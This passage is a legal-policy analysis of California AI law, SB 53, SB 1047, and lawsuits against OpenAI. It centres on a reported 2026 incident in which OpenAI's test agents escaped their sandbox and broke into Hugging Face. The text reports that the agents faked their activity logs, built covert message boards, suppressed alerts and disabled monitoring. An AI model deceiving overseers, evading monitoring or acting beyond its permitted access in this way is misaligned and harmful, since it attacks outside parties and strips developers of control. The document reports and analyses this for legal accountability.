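- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The clauses on model weights and loss of control don't apply because nobody was hurt, even though OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents. The clause on catastrophic risk fits the conduct better, because SB 53's definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the known damage at Hugging Face was far smaller. Arnold and Llerena (2026) ruled out all three clauses in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident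 Is Not Mandatory*.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In a reading closer to the text, Arnold and Llerena argued that the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

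In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR's report makes deception considerably easier to argue.

The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to meet, because most improvements in AI increase the possible consequences of a model's actions, and this incident fell far short of mass injury. Still, an unsupervised attack on an outside company is much closer to the law's examples of catastrophic conduct than a better test score would be.

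On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told an Assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the threshold as death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Snow was clearly right by that summary, but it omits the deception clause. Under the full definition, his answer was reasonable given what was public that day, but it became more doubtful after METR reported on the logs.

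Even a compulsory report would have given the state little information. SB 53 requires such a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. OpenAI's voluntary announcement contained more. Arnold and Llerena wanted officials to be able to ask how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that took and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. SB 53 gives OES no express power to demand those answers.

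### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local in September that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. It would not have required injury or deception. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but its case would have been weaker than under SB 53. The bill would have given developers 72 hours after learning of an incident to report it to the attorney general.

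OpenAI would not necessarily have been liable under SB 1047, because a model's escape was not in itself a violation. To win a penalty, the attorney general would have had to prove that OpenAI had breached one of the bill's duties, for instance by failing to follow its safety protocol, and that the breach had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a "critical harm" as the bill defined it, so a break-in at one company might have been enough if it damaged or stole property. But the duty to take reasonable care before using a model did not apply to use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. The state might have had a case under the duties that applied from the start of training, such as those on security and the safety protocol, but the public record is not enough to tell whether it would have won.

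The yearly audits in SB 1047 might have helped to settle what OpenAI did wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, could investigate only on terms that OpenAI accepted. They studied the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An auditor would have had to check whether the company was following its protocol, though a yearly audit might not have taken place before July.

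### Calls to change the law

An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that AI companies do not have to report every cybersecurity incident under SB 53. That limit is sensible, because an ordinary theft of customer records from an AI company reveals little about catastrophic risk, and the governor's working group had warned that trivial reports can overwhelm an agency. But in this case the AI was the attacker, and the law was supposed to collect that sort of evidence.

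According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic published these cases voluntarily. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Mission Local reported that SB 53 covered none of these incidents either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

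Arnold and Llerena proposed making companies report unexpected behavior, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, and serious security failures, even if nobody was hurt. They argued that a broad trigger would place little burden on companies as long as the reports stayed short, and that less urgent incidents could wait for a periodic report. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, so they have the same gap. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, also concluded that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the governor's working group, co-wrote the study.

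Newsom's office defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Under the law, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations about which models and developers the law should cover, but not about which incidents developers must report. Only the Legislature can widen the definition of a reportable incident.

On August 21, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Developers would have to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These changes would require particular precautions, which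 SB 53 had mostly avoided doing, but would not make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could form a "moat" around established companies because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. The objection is weak if the new duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kimura also acknowledged that more capable models may need these protections anyway.

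## Liability after SB 53: the state's suit against OpenAI and the new bills (September to December 2026)

SB 53 left existing liability in place. Under one of its closing clauses, its duties add to those in other laws, so a developer that publishes every required document can still lose a negligence case. The law does override city and county regulation of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, as the law firm O'Melveny noted, so San Francisco could not pass its own version of SB 1047.

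In the fall of 2026, a legal nonprofit, a coalition of advocacy groups and California's attorney general each sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. All three relied on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general statute that predates SB 53 and prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

### How a disclosure can end up in court

In a negligence case, a published frontier AI framework can help show that the developer foresaw a danger and knew of a precaution against it. California's Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, that jurors may treat an employer's own safety rules as evidence of what due care required. Breaking such a rule doesn't by itself prove negligence, since a cautious company may promise more than the law requires. The injured person must also prove that the developer's lapse caused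 the injury.

A broken promise can also count as deception. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the same court let a UCL case proceed over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech, although Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. A developer's claims about how it tests its models look similar to Nike's statements. When the state sues, it has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people, not that a customer relied on it.

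The UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices also lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of another statute. In 1998 the court allowed a private group to sue a supermarket chain over cigarette sales to minors, although the criminal law against those sales gave the group no right to sue. Voters narrowed the UCL in 2004, and private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property themselves. AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, has no enforcement clause of its own, and LawAI expects that it would be enforced through the UCL.

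A breach of SB 53 could serve as the unlawful practice in the same way. Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, but that rule does not expressly stop an injured competitor or customer from seeking a court order under the UCL. A judge might still conclude that the Legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the state. California's courts developed these doctrines in cases about police cars, shoes and cigarettes, and have not yet applied them to a frontier AI framework.

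### A hacking law and a missing defense

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued first, on September 29. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST is seeking a court order to prevent further unauthorized access, but not damages.

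OpenAI might argue that its agents, not the company, did the hacking. LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". California did change liability law in 2025, then, through a separate and much shorter statute than SB 53. A developer can still raise other defenses, such as that it could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

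The nonprofit LASST has two difficulties. The computer crime law punishes people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack afterwards. Losing the autonomy defense doesn't prove that the company knew. LASST must also show a loss of its own, and in its complaint it cites the "dozens of hours" its staff spent briefing regulators and the public on the incident. That argument has some legal support. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, provided the work was not preparation for the lawsuit.

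Hugging Face would not have the second problem. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the nonprofit went ahead because the company, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was taking no action, which he attributed to "structural reasons". An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

### People v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. He sued OpenAI on November 16.

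California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The state mainly argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and sometimes took deceptive or destructive steps to finish a task. According to the state, OpenAI still removed safeguards for testing, ran the tests in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

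As evidence of foreseeability, the complaint cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade, but a general warning does not show that anyone should have expected this attack. The events of early July are stronger evidence. According to LASST, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, agents had turned an internal software tool into a covert message board and seized control of it. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7. The agents quickly built another board, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began within days. If that account is accurate, OpenAI had seen its containment fail shortly before the intrusion.

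The deception claim is that OpenAI's practice did not match its public statements. The company had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. These include the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

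OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The count doesn't show how serious the incidents were. The state obtained it through an investigation under general law, whereas SB 53 would have required a report only of incidents that met its narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

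Bonta says OpenAI should have given him much more in response to his subpoenas. The complaint describes what he received as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that the company obstructed the investigation. If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents and its employees to testify.

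OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Xinhua reported that the company has also restricted internet access further and isolated its tests more fully.

The point about other labs is relevant but won't decide the case. An industry's normal practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry can lag behind. For that reason, Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault in 1932 for not carrying radios, even though few tugs had them. As Johnson noted, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. A court could find this practice common but still inadequate.

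### The nuisance claim

A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, such as blocking a road or fouling a river. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anything connected to the internet. He said OpenAI's actions threatened the "safety, health, and well-being of society" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

California courts have applied nuisance law very broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, however, a California judge rejected a nuisance case against opioid makers, finding too little proof that their marketing had led to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

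The lead paint was still on the walls when the court ruled, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over. Bonta therefore has to prove a continuing danger, so the other losses of control are very important to this claim. OpenAI's new safeguards help its defense against this claim, but they cannot undo any past deception under the UCL.

### What the state could win

Bonta wants orders that stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants restitution of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the UCL.

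That last sum depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted each misled customer, and there were a hypothetical 100,000 of them, the maximum would be $500 million. California courts have accepted large counts. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. The deception claim is therefore probably worth far more to the state than a claim that counts only incidents.

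| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | Claims against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for a civil penalty | Breach of a duty that causes harm or an imminent threat | Missing document or report, false statement or breach of the framework | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
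| Damages for the harm | Yes, including punitive damages | None | None |
| Restitution or surrender of profits | Not specified | None | Both |
| Court orders | Yes | Not specified | Yes |

SB 1047 would have let the state recover damages, which the UCL does not allow. The UCL does allow restitution, but that returns only what a defendant took from someone, and OpenAI took no payment from Hugging Face, the company its agents attacked. Even if the state wins completely, Hugging Face could therefore get nothing except perhaps some protection from another attack. General law does reach this conduct more easily than the vetoed bill would have, because Bonta does not have to fit the incident into SB 1047's duties, some of which exempted models in use only for evaluation.

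SB 53 is largely absent from the case. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances, and the penalties reported by Xinhua and Headwaters Wire are the UCL's, not SB 53's $1 million. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 is an unlawful practice under the UCL, and the alleged failure to carry out promised monitoring would fit that argument well.

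Other states have gone further under their own general laws. Boone reported that at least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's ten-count suit includes negligence, gross negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Wiener had considered strict liability for SB 1047 and rejected it. In September, Florida also asked for a temporary order blocking OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

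### Using the companies' warnings against them

Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Whitmer is among their lawyers.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its case on the defendants' own statements. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing to sell shares, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

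These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger unforeseeable. They are weaker evidence that a particular practice is unfair today or that a judge should order a particular remedy. California's courts sometimes decline UCL claims that would require them to settle complicated economic policy, and a request to freeze five companies' research is clearly the kind they might decline. Bonta's request is easier to grant because it concerns one company's testing and a known series of failures.

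The suit also shows a drawback of relying on disclosure. Future plaintiffs can use an executive's frank statements about risk as evidence, which gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements. SB 53 limits how much a large frontier developer can withhold, but it doesn't limit how vague the developer's disclosures can be.

### Audits as evidence

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on outside checking of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. When State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, the bill would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models. Developers could then use the certification as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

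The legislation as signed makes an audit relevant to liability but not conclusive. Suppose a developer passes an audit in March, ignores alarming test results in May and releases a model that injures someone in June. The audit certificate could have defeated the victim's claim under the original proposal, but under the signed law the jury can consider both the audit and the test results. Courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations similarly.

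The rule gives nobody a new ground to sue, but it preserves existing liability for harm, as Weil and Arnold had wanted when they warned the governor's working group about safe harbors for developers. A careful developer still benefits from a favorable audit because it is persuasive evidence. An unfavorable audit may help the other side just as much, which could discourage companies from seeking audits that aren't required.

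### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York followed a path similar to California's, but within a single bill. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois also followed the transparency model.

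Congress could override all three laws, and the effect on lawsuits would depend on the wording of the federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. It covered documentation and civil liability requirements aimed at AI models but spared general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Under that text, SB 53 would have been unenforceable, and the rule against blaming an autonomous AI might have been too. Bonta's UCL and nuisance claims would probably have survived. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

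A broader clause could also block ordinary lawsuits. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that a federal law barring state "requirements" about smoking and health in cigarette advertising also blocked some claims for damages over inadequate warnings, but not claims that cigarette companies had lied. Similar wording in a federal AI law might block negligence suits while allowing deception suits. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

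Disclosure laws also face a constitutional threat. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to describe its training data. Legal experts fear that an appeals court ruling could undermine AI transparency laws across the country, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A suit over misleading statements does not depend on compelled disclosure, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Courts may therefore find it easier to strike down transparency laws, which politicians preferred as the safer course, than the liability those laws were meant to avoid.

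### Substitute or preparation?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) argued that companies' better knowledge of their risks favors liability, while their inability to pay for large harms favors regulation. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, which is a reason to use liability and regulation together. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reached a similar conclusion in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. They argued that companies may take too little care when they cannot tell how much a court will demand, and that a regulatory minimum can correct this. SB 53 provides information but sets no minimum standard of care, so it only partly addresses the problem.

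In 2025 Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, proposed replacing some liability with oversight. Private bodies would certify frontier developers under government supervision, and developers who joined would be protected from suits over their customers' misuse. He argues that liability gives developers poor guidance because courts act slowly and juries are unpredictable. The cases of 2026 lend this some support. Nobody can yet say whether OpenAI's maximum UCL penalty is $400,000 or $400 million, and a company cannot easily decide which precautions to take when the range is that wide.

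Gabriel Weil, who pressed the governor's working group on liability, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been uninsurable disasters. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. The Hugging Face attack is close to the case he had in mind, and in its warning about insurers, Anthropic conceded his premise that some of these risks are uninsurable. But neither the UCL nor an order to abate a nuisance provides punitive damages, so Bonta's suit cannot test Weil's proposal.

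The lawsuits show that disclosure can lead to liability, but they relied mostly on disclosures that SB 53 did not require. LASST drew on technical reports that OpenAI and METR had released voluntarily, and Bonta got his count of incidents by investigating. The incident reports that SB 53 requires are confidential, so an injured person would ordinarily have to sue first and then ask a court for the developer's copies.
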